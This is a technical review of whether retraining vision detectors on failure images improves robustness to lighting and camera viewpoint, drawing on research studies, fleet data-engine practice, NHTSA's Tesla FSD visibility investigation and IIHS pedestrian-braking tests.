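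A later study of TaxiNet had more success with adding failures. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, estimated the positions and headings from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway. They added images from these unsafe states, in the morning and at night, to the original training data and continued training the network. The unsafe set shrank by 20%. Estimation errors also fell by 10% on a runway that had supplied none of the added images. They did not test whether adding the same number of ordinary images would have worked as well.

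They also found that the size of the estimation error is a poor guide to which images matter. The aircraft recovered from some states with large errors and stayed on the runway, but it gradually drove off the runway from others with small errors. An engineer who collects the images with the largest errors may therefore fill part of the training set with harmless mistakes.

### When each strategy should win

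Training on failure images has less of an advantage when the alternative training data is better. Dreossi and colleagues found that failure images beat reworked old images by about ten points. Compared with an equal number of general images, failure images raised precision on close cars by 4.5 points and lowered recall by one. Compared with new, varied images of the runway, they did anywhere from three points better to twelve points worse. These scores measure different things, so only the direction is comparable. HUDD, a method that groups failures by heatmap, fits the same pattern, beating random selection by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

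A simple model shows why the result depends on the failure. Suppose the error rate in a condition is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images showing that condition, and images of one condition don't affect the error rate in another. A detector trained on 10,000 images has an error rate of 40% in one weak condition and 2% in all others. The weak condition is as common in training as in use. An engineer then adds 1,000 images.

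| Weak condition | Overall error before | After 1,000 varied images | After 1,000 targeted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of images, learnable | 2.38% | 2.27% | 2.10% |
| 0.1% of images, learnable | 2.04% | 1.94% | 2.00% |
| 1% of images, not learnable | 2.38% | 2.29% | 2.38% |

In the first row, only ten of the 1,000 varied images show the weak condition, so adding them lowers the error on that condition only from 40% to 38%. Targeted images lower it to 12%, a large enough drop that the average error across all conditions is also lower than with varied images.

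In the second row, the condition is ten times rarer. Targeted images cut its error from 40% to 4%, but the condition contributes so little to the average that varied images give a lower average error. Which strategy is better then depends on how much harm an error does. If the rare condition is a child on the road at dusk, the engineer should probably choose targeted images and accept the slightly worse average.

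The third row represents a condition that the detector can't learn, perhaps because the camera records too little information. Targeted images are wasted in that case, and also when the engineer has blamed the wrong condition. Varied images reduce the second risk because the engineer can add them without first identifying which condition causes the failures.

The model leaves out interference between conditions, which can make targeting harmful, as it was with the intersection images. It also leaves out transfer, where learning one condition helps with another. Still, it helps explain the TaxiNet result. The original network failed in 45% of the runs, so training on randomly varied data already meant training on many failures. After that, the main remaining weakness was confined to a short stretch of runway. Targeting had more potential to help there, but the markings were hidden.

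If random tests often reveal failures, the engineer should add varied data first. Searching for failures becomes worthwhile once they are rare, and the engineer should train on the images the search finds only after a controlled test has confirmed what caused the failures.

### Comparisons since 2025

Newer studies also bear on the choice, some of them with matched budgets, but none isolates lighting or viewpoint.

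Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, looked for weaknesses in detectors that find vehicles in pictures taken from directly above. They generated 5,453 synthetic images of nine kinds of scene and trained nine detectors, pairing each of three designs with each of three real datasets. All nine detectors were weak on urban scenes, and seven were weak on industrial scenes. The researchers then added about 2,000 real images for each weak kind of scene. Average precision on the synthetic images rose by 0.9 to 13.4 points.

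For the detectors trained on one of the collections, they also tried replacing the targeted images with the same number of random images from two other data sets. For two of the three detector designs, the random images lowered the score in most kinds of scene, while the targeted images raised it by up to 11.7 points.

That is a large difference, but the random images were a poor match for the task. One of their two sources was COCO, which contains everyday photographs rather than aerial views. New aerial images of randomly chosen places would have been a fairer control. The gains were also measured on the same synthetic images used to identify the weak scenes. For both these images and the added real ones, two AI models proposed boxes and a person approved or rejected them, so part of the gain may come from learning how that procedure draws boxes. Both problems make the benefit of targeting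 look larger, though they don't affect the diagnosis of weak scenes.

In robot manipulation, *Fail2Progress* (2025) reports a wider gap. Robots that learned from simulated data built around their failures succeeded in 86% of trials, compared with 48% when the software varied the objects and surroundings at random. The lead grew from 31 points with three objects to 46 with seven. This fits the model above, since more objects allow more arrangements and random sampling then produces the troublesome ones less often. But the task was to predict and plan how to handle objects, so the result is weak evidence about lighting or camera position.

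Choosing which images to alter can also help. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) describes a method that augments only selected training images, to strengthen features that a network learns slowly. It consistently did better than augmenting the whole data set. But when the diffusion model started from pure noise instead of from real images, adding the generated images made a ResNet-18 classifier perform worse than training on the original data alone.

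Adding general data does not reliably help either. *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection* (2026) added generated images to six data sets and found no uniform improvement. The best amount of generated data differed between data sets, and filtering the images for quality did not consistently help. The experiments used three training runs per condition but only one pool of generated images, so another pool might give different results.

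None of these comparisons settles the matter for lighting and viewpoint. A fair test would train at least three versions of the detector, each several times from different starting weights:

1. one on the original data alone, to show how much results vary by luck
2. one with extra images drawn at random from the condition space
3. one with the same number of extra images chosen from failures

The tester would then compare the versions on new random images, scoring each condition separately, and search equally hard for each version's own failures. This way, no version would gain an advantage just because another had failed on the test images.

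The budget should also include the work of finding the failures. *F4R* (2026), a study of robots that improve after failures, compares simulated training concentrated on diagnosed failures with broad random variation, and gives each method one hour to prepare its data. The hour consists of ten minutes of simulated runs and 50 minutes of preparation, which for the targeted method includes diagnosing the failures, rebuilding the scenes in the simulator and checking them. Matching only the number of images would have left this work out of the comparison.

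## Do the gains carry over to real images?

A network retrained on rendered failures can improve greatly on new renderings but very little on photographs. In one experiment on viewpoint, accuracy rose by 51 percentage points on renderings and by 1.5 on a varied set of photographs. The failures carry over better than the gains. When researchers rebuilt simulated scenes with real objects, the classifier's result on the real scene usually matched its result on the simulated one.

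### Rebuilding simulated scenes

In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) made a 3D model of a studio room and gathered real objects with matching 3D models, some of which they scanned themselves. They adjusted the models' surfaces by hand because ordinary scanning doesn't capture how metal reflects light. Their software then varied each object's position and orientation in the simulated room and recorded which scenes a ResNet-18 classifier got wrong.

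For each object, the researchers chose five renderings that the classifier got wrong and five that it got right. They then photographed the real object in the same pose, using a phone app to match the rendering closely. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the rendering and the photograph or wrong on both. Guessing would give about 50% agreement, since half of the chosen renderings were failures. Agreement tended to be higher for simple, non-metallic objects, such as a bowl and a sandal, than for a hammer and a drill.

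Some of the disagreement may come from small differences in object placement, since Madan and colleagues found that a tiny camera movement can turn a correct answer into an error. Photographing each scene twice, removing the object and putting it back between shots, would have shown how often these differences alone change the result.

Agreement of 85% between simulated and real results is good enough for finding failures but not for estimating how often they occur. If 50 of 1,000 simulated scenes are failures, and each result has an 85% chance of holding in reality, then about 43 of the 50 failures are real. But about 143 of the 950 apparent successes also fail in reality, so the real failure rate is almost 19%, nearly four times the simulated rate of 5%.

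The test with rebuilt scenes used one classifier in one room, and it varied the objects' poses but not the light. The phone videos that Dong and colleagues made for ViewFool also suggest that the failures carry over to real images, since a classifier misclassified seven of eight real objects when they were filmed near the viewpoint that the search had chosen.

### Oranges under a projector

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) tested whether training on rendered lighting helps with photographs. They described the light around an object with 49 numbers for each of three colours, so it could only vary gradually with direction. They then used gradients from a differentiable renderer to change the light until the classifier made a mistake, usually in fewer than ten steps.

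The researchers trained three versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and added rendered images to the training data for two of them. They then tested the networks on 500 photographs of oranges that they took in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light. Each accuracy is an average over five networks of the same version.

| Training images | Accuracy on the photographs |
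|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| With 100 images under random light | 40.4% |
| With 100 images under light chosen to cause errors | 65.8% |

All three versions scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test. The comparison also used equal numbers of added images. Random light accounts for 36 points of the improvement, and choosing the light to cause errors adds another 25.

But the test covered one kind of object in one laboratory. Because every photograph showed an orange, a network that had just become more likely to answer "orange" would also have scored higher. The ordinary test is a weak check for this bias, since only one category in 100 is oranges. Photographs of lemons and tennis balls under the same projector would have been a better check.

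The renderer also treated every surface as matte and ignored light bouncing between objects. Those assumptions roughly fit an orange, but not a wet road or a polished car. Liu and colleagues call their experiments preliminary.

### Training against bad viewpoints

Viewpoint-invariant adversarial training, or VIAT, tests the same idea for viewpoint with many more objects. Ruan and colleagues collected 1,000 synthetic objects, ten in each of 100 ImageNet categories, and built a radiance field for each. Nine objects per category were for training and the tenth was for testing. The procedure has five steps:

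1. Train a classifier on photographs of the 100 categories.
2. Run GMVFool, the search for several regions of bad viewpoints, on every training object. This takes 50 updates per object.
3. Choose one object per category at random and update its bad viewpoints ten more times against the current classifier.
4. Draw a viewpoint for each object and render it. About half of the time, the viewpoint comes from the regions found for another object in the same category.
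5. Train on a mixture of one rendering to 32 photographs. Return to step 3 until the classifier has completed 60 rounds.

Step 3 keeps the amount of rendering manageable. Each update needs 100 renderings, so ten updates for all 900 training objects would take 900,000 renderings per round, compared with 100,000 for one object per category. Step 4 addresses overfitting, because the search found less varied viewpoints late in training. Sharing viewpoints within a category restores some variety. This works because similar objects, such as different sofas, tend to cause errors from similar angles.

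The table shows accuracy on ImageNet photographs and on renderings from viewpoints that GMVFool selected. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Training | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, renderings | ViT-B/16, photographs | ViT-B/16, renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| With common views | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| With random views | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
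| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

VIAT beat training on random views by 26 points on ResNet-50 and by 16 on ViT-B/16, with almost no loss on ordinary photographs. It also worked on new objects, unlike the retraining by Alcorn and colleagues, perhaps because VIAT trained on nine 3D models per category instead of one.

In the longer version of the work, Ruan and colleagues applied VIAT to eight network designs and tested them on ImageNet-V+, a set of 100,000 renderings from bad viewpoints. Accuracy rose by 14 to 64 points. However, ImageNet-V+ shows all 1,000 objects, including the 900 used for training, so these gains come partly from testing the networks on objects they were trained on.

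### From renderings to photographs

The same ResNet-50 improved much less on photographs. The first two rows below give results for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which are difficult image collections. The other rows are for datasets that show each object from several viewpoints.

| Photographs | Standard training | With random views | VIAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNet | 35.9% | 36.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 19.0% | 18.7% | 20.3% |
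| CO3D | 64.7% | 64.9% | 66.0% |
| OOWL | 51.4% | 51.2% | 52.1% |
| MIRO | 57.4% | 58.8% | 65.9% |

Ruan and colleagues also tested five kinds of object from Objectron, a collection of videos filmed in everyday places. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points for shoes, 0.9 for chairs, 1.4 for mugs, 3.2 for computers and 5.5 for cameras. The smallest gains could be due to chance, but VIAT did better than standard training on every collection, which would be unlikely if all the gains were due to chance.

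Retraining could work on photographs and still produce a small average gain, because most photographs show objects from ordinary angles. Suppose VIAT raised accuracy on unusual views from 9% to 60% in photographs too, and changed nothing else. If one photograph in 20 showed such a view, overall accuracy would rise by about 2.5 points. The average gain on the five Objectron categories was 2.3 points.

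The result for MIRO fits this explanation. Of the three multi-view collections, it is the only one with viewpoints spread over a whole sphere around each object, and it had by far the largest gain (8.5 points). But MIRO has only 12 categories, and the explanation doesn't fit ObjectNet well, where many objects are rotated and the gain was still only 1.5 points. Reporting accuracy separately for ordinary and unusual views would show how much of the improvement from retraining carried over.

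### Cameras on other vehicles

When a carmaker puts the same vision system into a taller vehicle, the camera's viewpoint changes. In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) studied networks that turn a camera image into a map of the road seen from above. They scored each network by the intersection over union of the area it marked as occupied by vehicles and the area vehicles really occupied.

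The researchers transformed real photographs instead of modelling streets by hand. Their software estimates the depth of each pixel, builds a surface from those depths, and renders that surface from a new camera position. They trained the depth estimator using correct distances from lidar recordings. The original photographs covered 120 degrees and the final images only 50, so the software could move the camera without leaving blank edges.

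All the training images came from real drives, but every test image from a new camera position came from a simulator, because no public collection covers such large changes. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the repair works on a real vehicle. The only real test images came from the original camera position and were used to measure the domain gap. A network trained on real images scored 17.0% on simulated images from that position, 7.5 points lower than on real ones, which is a large gap relative to the scores.

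The table gives scores for six new camera positions. The network receives each image along with numbers for the camera's position and angle. For the third column, the researchers paired images from the new positions with the original camera's numbers.

| Change to the camera | Original network | Original network, old camera numbers | Trained on transformed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch −10° | 1.4% | 7.8% | 16.5% |
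| Pitch −5° | 3.7% | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| Pitch +5° | 1.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Depth 1.5 m | 1.7% | 15.6% | 17.4% |
| Raised 0.2 m | 9.4% | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| Raised 0.8 m | 0.3% | 17.0% | 21.4% |

Training on transformed images raised the average score from 3.0% to 17.7%, about what it was at the original camera position. But supplying the original position's camera numbers raised it to 13.3% without retraining, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar numbers rather than the unfamiliar picture. Retraining added most where the camera's pitch had changed. The retrained scores are slightly inflated, because Klinghoffer and colleagues trained three versions for each position and reported the one that scored best on the test.

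Those three versions differed in how many of the 30,000 training images the software had transformed. Transforming 25% or 50% of the images worked better than transforming all of them, probably because a network trained only on transformed images learned from their errors and had no original photographs to offset them.

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025), a more recent test of the same approach, converts whole data sets to a different camera arrangement and reports better results for every detector tested. *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (2026) finds that changing the cameras can still affect performance greatly, and that the effect depends strongly on the network's design. Its scenes come from the CARLA simulator, so the question about real cameras remains open.

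### The same road by day and by night

For lighting, *DarkDriving* avoids the problem of simulated test images by using paired photographs. Wang and colleagues used these pairs to train software that brightens night images before a detector processes them. They tested the software on real night images with two versions of the car detector YOLOv11, one trained on general photographs and one fine-tuned on daytime images from the test field. The scores are average precision.

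| Detector | Night images | Night images after brightening |
|---|---|---|
| General | 31.6% | 36.3% |
| Fine-tuned on the field by day | 16.6% | 55.0% |

Fine-tuning on daytime images almost halved the score on real night photographs. The best brightening method more than reversed this drop, but the other five all made the general detector worse. Wang and colleagues did not fine-tune a detector on the night images, so the experiment doesn't test whether retraining would have worked better than brightening.

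The test was also easier than one on a new road, because the researchers split each drive at random into training and test images. A test image may show nearly the same view as a training image taken moments earlier. On night images from nuScenes, a collection recorded on public roads, brightening the front camera's images raised a camera-only detector's average precision from 13.4% to only 14.8%. An earlier method trained on artificially darkened nuScenes images reached 17.6%. The two methods differ in design, but the result suggests that synthetic images of the right streets can be as useful as real night images of other streets.

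The pairs could also show whether artificial darkness causes the same failures as real darkness. A tester would darken each daytime image, run a detector on the darkened image and the real night image, and compare which cars the detector missed in each.

### Why the gains shrink

The domain gap between renderings and photographs is one reason the gains may not carry over. A network can learn to recognise a rendered hammer from below and still fail on a real one, because renderings simplify the reflections from metal. Leclerc and colleagues found that results on renderings and photographs disagreed for metallic objects, which suggests that surface materials deserve particular attention.

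Another reason is that several things change together in a real scene. In *3DB*, the classifier recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. When the researchers filled the simulated mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, the classifier's prediction was the same for all the mixtures at only 21% of the viewpoints. Raising a real camera above a mug therefore changes both the angle and the visible contents, whereas renderings of an empty mug show the network only the change in angle. The background can also matter. The classifier was generally accurate on an orange enlarged to twice its size, but failed on it in one brightly lit mountain scene.

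The training objects may also be unlike most real ones. Leclerc and colleagues rendered one 3D model per category in an easy pose on a white background. Their bowl was recognised in 17.5% of renderings, compared with 84% of ImageNet's photographs of bowls, while their baseball was recognised in 100% of renderings, compared with 66% of photographs. Accuracy on a single shape can therefore be far below or above accuracy on its category. VIAT's nine shapes per category are better, but they still cover few of the chairs or shoes a camera might record.

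### What narrows the gap

Transforming real photographs addresses the shortage of shapes, because the photographs show real vehicles with real paint and dirt. It works only for moderate camera movements, since a photograph doesn't show the far side of an object. Larger movements require 3D models, and several varied models per category are likely to help more than extra views of one model.

Training on several camera positions at once can also help. Klinghoffer and colleagues trained one network on a mixture of original images and images transformed to three new positions. It scored 20.6% on the positions it had trained on and 17.8% on the others, but all of these test images were simulated too.

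Mixing unaltered photographs into the training data protects performance on ordinary images, but the best mix varies. Renderings made up 3% of the images in VIAT, while transformed images worked best at 25% to 50% of the vehicle data. An engineer therefore has to choose the mix by testing on real photographs of the target condition, then measure the final gain on held-out photographs.

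## What do records from cars on the road show?

Every new car with driver assistance carries cameras, so carmakers can look for failures in far more real images than any laboratory could take. Tesla, Waymo and Nvidia say they do this and report good results, but they publish little about lighting and almost nothing about viewpoint. A US investigation has linked Tesla's driving software to nine crashes in glare, fog or dust. Insurance researchers found that automatic braking for pedestrians prevents many crashes in daylight and under street lamps, but they found no benefit on unlit roads.

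### How a fleet runs the loop

A car can't upload everything it records, so its software has to pick out moments that may contain a failure. The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Engineers write triggers, which are rules for saving a few seconds of video. A trigger might respond when the driver brakes hard although the model reports a clear road.
2. Other triggers compare the model with itself. If it reports nobody at 60 metres but finds a pedestrian at 30, it probably missed that person earlier.
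3. The car uploads the clip, and people or software label it, often with the help of the later frames.
4. Engineers retrain the model on these clips and on ordinary driving.
5. The new model runs silently in customers' cars, which is known as shadow mode. It receives the camera images, but the old model or the driver still controls the car.
6. Clips on which the new model disagrees with the driver or the old model go back to step 3. When few serious disagreements remain, the company releases the new model.

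Triggers that rely on the driver's reactions work worst in the dark, because drivers also have trouble seeing. Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians by day and 100 on dark roads, and drivers brake hard for 60 of the daytime pedestrians but only 30 of those in the dark. The company receives twice as many clips from daytime as from dark roads and may conclude that darkness is the smaller problem. Comparing detections with later frames reduces this bias, since the headlights eventually reach most pedestrians.

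Shadow mode has a different weakness. The recording can't show how the drive would have ended with the new model driving, because if that model had braked earlier, every later image would have looked different.

Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's work on AI, gave figures for the company's "data engine" in a talk at the CVPR vision conference in June 2021. To prepare its cars to drive without radar, Tesla had written 221 triggers, gone through seven rounds of shadow mode and collected a million short clips. Some triggers responded to flickering detections or disagreements between camera and radar, and one responded when a car entered or left a tunnel, where the light changes abruptly.

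At its AI Day that August, Tesla described retraining its network to handle poor visibility. Without radar, the network had lost track of the vehicle ahead when snow thrown up by a truck obscured the camera's view. Tesla collected about 10,000 similar clips from its fleet and labelled them with software within a week. After retraining, the network kept track of the vehicle. Tesla showed this on video but gave no failure rate on held-out clips.

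Nvidia published a more informative result on lighting in *Scalable Active Learning for Object Detection* (Haussmann, Fenzi and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to improve the detection of pedestrians and cyclists at night. The researchers ran several trained networks on unlabelled recordings and selected the images on which the networks disagreed most, while experts chose the same number by hand for comparison. The automatically selected images raised average precision about three times as much as the hand-picked ones for pedestrians, and 4.4 times as much for bicycles. Nvidia measured these gains itself. The experiment compares two ways of choosing images, so it doesn't show how many crashes the retrained detector would prevent.

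In *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at Waymo, a driverless taxi company, argue for selecting objects that are rare in the training data instead of objects that are difficult for the detector, because some difficult objects are too poorly recorded to learn from. They report an improvement of about 31% on rare objects. However, their detector uses lidar, so the result is weak evidence about cameras at dusk.

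Waymo also publishes driving recordings labeled by time of day. In the original release, 79 of the 798 training segments were recorded at night and 73 at dawn or dusk. Outsiders can use the recordings to test a detector in each kind of light, but not to check how well Waymo's own perception system works. The closest company work on viewpoint is the study by Klinghoffer and colleagues, several of them at Nvidia, which tested new camera positions only in simulation.

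### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened a case on Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. NHTSA's opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), listed four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The case covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles.

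On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. Its new notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

In 2024 NHTSA asked whether FSD reacted properly to poor visibility, but in 2026 it narrowed its question to the software that judges whether the cameras can see well enough, which Tesla calls degradation detection. Tesla introduced this software when it began removing radar in mid-2021. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of these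 FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said in 2021 that it had fixed this kind of failure for snow.

Tesla began work on an update to the degradation software on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. It would not necessarily have prevented them, because an earlier warning helps only if the driver responds in time. Nine crashes are also too few to reliably estimate the share of such crashes that the update might affect. Even if the nine were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

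Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes during part of the period. The same limits would hinder retraining, because a company that can't search its records for crashes in glare can't easily collect them to retrain on.

The notices don't break down the nine crashes by glare, fog and dust. Only glare is strictly a lighting change, since fog and dust block the view at any light level. Ordinary darkness is largely outside the investigation. NHTSA's later *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car can't clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness.

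### Tesla's position and the state of the case

Tesla has been much more confident in public than in its analysis of the crashes. In a companion notice from the day of the upgrade, NHTSA cites an April 2025 earnings call in which Tesla announced a breakthrough called "direct photon-counting" and said it eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. Working from raw sensor values can help, as Yoshimura and colleagues found, but it can't restore clipped highlights or remove fog from the road.

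In July 2026 NHTSA asked Tesla whether 15 public statements were accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Another was the company's claim that FSD can drive in a whiteout. But Musk has acknowledged that the cameras don't work optimally in the dark and have particular trouble with small animals, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*.

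The July letter contains 24 requests, and several go straight to the steps of the loop. For both the old and the updated degradation software, NHTSA wants to know:

- how many training, validation and test images Tesla used, and how many of them show fog, glare or dust
- how often the software was right, raised a false alarm or missed a degraded view
- whether Tesla changed the warning threshold because of photon counting

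The agency also asked how Tesla defines "regressions", a term common in Tesla's internal documents, and requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It wants the expected and actual reduction in crashes for each software change. It also asked about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A better detector of poor visibility could prevent fewer crashes than it otherwise would if drivers overlook its warnings.

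Software that detects poor visibility can give more false warnings than correct ones. Suppose 1% of driving minutes involve blinding glare or thick fog, and the software flags 90% of those minutes but also 5% of the clear ones. In 10,000 minutes, it would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. Raising the threshold for a warning would prevent many of the false ones but miss more dangerous minutes. NHTSA therefore asked whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false braking in poor visibility had increased the number of missed hazards. On the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking that covered 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

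Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but at the company's request NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). The eight include the questions on regressions, the details of each crash and the actual reduction in crashes. The counts of training images were still due on 12 August.

An October timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still lists the case as an engineering analysis. By early December 2026, the case appears not to have led to a recall or been closed, and NHTSA had not publicly concluded that the cars have a defect.

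Outsiders may never see the most useful answers. In March, Tesla asked the agency to withhold information about eight incidents as confidential business information (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026). Companies must also report crashes in which driver assistance was engaged shortly beforehand. Tesla blacked out the crash description and the software version in two such reports on fatal crashes, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether a crash happened before or after a repair.

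### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

The statistics are better for automatic emergency braking, because many cars have it and many otherwise similar cars don't. It applies the brakes when a camera, usually together with radar, detects an imminent collision. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, studied nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022). Cars that could brake for pedestrians had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes than cars without the system.

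The system reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% in the dark under street lamps, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads. About three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so the system helped least in conditions where many of the deaths occur.

Darkness may not be the only reason for the lack of benefit on unlit roads. These roads often have higher speed limits, and Cicchino also found no benefit where the limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or more. A faster car needs a longer distance to stop, even if its camera detects the pedestrian equally well.

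Track tests can separate the effect of darkness from that of speed by running cars at the same speed in light and in darkness. In 2022 the IIHS drove 23 car models towards a pedestrian dummy on a dark track, with low beams and with high beams.

| Rating in the dark | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Superior | 4 |
| Advanced | 7 |
| Basic | 8 |
| No credit | 4 |

Most of these models had received one of the two top ratings in the institute's daylight test, so darkness alone made many systems worse, though some still performed well. The following year the IIHS began requiring a good result at night for its highest safety award, which gave carmakers a commercial reason to improve.

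A smaller IIHS experiment, published in 2025, varied a pedestrian dummy's clothing and the street lighting. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88%, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. The Honda and the Mazda did worse when the dummy wore reflective strips like those on road workers' clothes. These strips make a person easier for drivers to see, so an engineer might not have thought to test them. Three car models are too few to tell how common the problem is, but the results suggest adding images of people wearing reflective strips to the training data.

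In 2024, NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, which requires new cars and light trucks in the US to brake automatically for pedestrians at speeds up to 45 mph (72 km/h). Most manufacturers have until September 2029 to comply. The vehicles must also avoid a dummy on a test track in daylight and in darkness, and the night tests use low beams and high beams. However, the test procedure excludes fog and smoke and avoids driving towards a low sun, so a car could pass every test and still fail in the conditions of the Tesla crashes.

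### Separating retraining from everything else

A drop in the crash rate after an update doesn't prove that retraining worked. Carmakers rarely change only the training images in an update, and the drivers, cars and routes may also change over the same period.

PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US government, reported in 2025 that automatic braking prevented 46% of front-to-rear crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. Between those periods, manufacturers replaced cameras, radars and processors as well as retraining their models, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from retraining. PARTS also found that pedestrian braking reduced crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%, far below Cicchino's 27%. The two studies covered different cars and crashes, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the systems got worse.

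FSD has changed in even more ways at once. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) reports that Musk described the memory bandwidth of Tesla's older computer as about one eighth of the newer one's. Cars with each computer are on the road. The number of paying FSD customers also rose from 1.04 million to 1.74 million between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. New customers may drive on different roads or watch the system more closely than experienced ones.

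Tesla attributes a 25-fold improvement in its "critical intervention rate" to a new image-processing network, according to the version 15 release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). The figure is Tesla's own and isn't broken down by lighting. The same release loosened driver monitoring in the faster driving modes. Drivers who pay less attention may intervene less often, which could improve the rate even if the model made as many mistakes as before.

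The number of cars that received an update is poor evidence that the update worked. Digital Trends makes this point about Tesla's December 2023 recall of some two million cars, which added warnings to Autopilot, the company's simpler driver-assistance system. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes in cars that already had it.

Engineers also need to know how far the cars drove in each condition. Suppose a company records ten crashes in glare one year and five the next. If its cars drove half as far in glare in the second year, the crash rate hasn't changed. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by visibility, so engineers can't calculate a crash rate for glare or fog from those totals alone.

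Small crash counts add to the uncertainty. If a fleet would normally have nine crashes in a year and a repair halves the risk, the expected difference is 4.5 crashes. Chance alone typically moves the difference between two such counts by about 3.7, so one year of records would not show whether the repair worked. Changes in more frequent events are easier to distinguish from chance. If the number of cases in which the model stops detecting a vehicle ahead fell from 900 to 450, the drop would be about 12 times the typical chance variation. The engineer would still have to show that these cases predict crashes.

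A carmaker could rule out most other explanations by choosing at random which cars receive the retrained model first. All the cars would have the same computer, and the company would compare cars with and without the new model over the same weeks, separately for glare, dusk and unlit roads. Tesla instead gave version 15 first to members of its early-access programme, who may differ from other drivers in how and where they use the system.

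## How much can the loop prove about safety?

A search that runs for days without finding a failure, as may happen after several rounds of retraining, doesn't prove that the detector is safe. The search times in Dreossi and colleagues' experiment, which rose from 6 hours to more than 50, seem to be evidence of safety, but a search can also miss failures because of its own limits. If the renderer draws every road dry, the search can't test headlights reflected in a puddle. It also can't test reflective strips on a pedestrian's clothes unless someone has made clothing part of the condition space.

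Search time in hours is also a poor measure, because a faster computer shortens the search without changing the detector. The number of images tested is more informative. If the tester draws settings at random, the share of images that fail is an estimate of the failure rate. Even a test with no failures sets an upper limit on that rate.

### The limit from a clean test

If a detector fails in a fraction p of runs, the probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). This equals 5% when

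p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A detector with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n runs. So 3,000 runs without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A single failure among the n runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 4.7/n.

Fatal crashes are too rare for this kind of proof. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) assumes that human drivers cause at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. On that assumption, a company would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that an automated car is no worse. *Certified Control* (2021) cites a requirement of 275 million miles (about 440 million kilometres), based on one death per 100 million miles.

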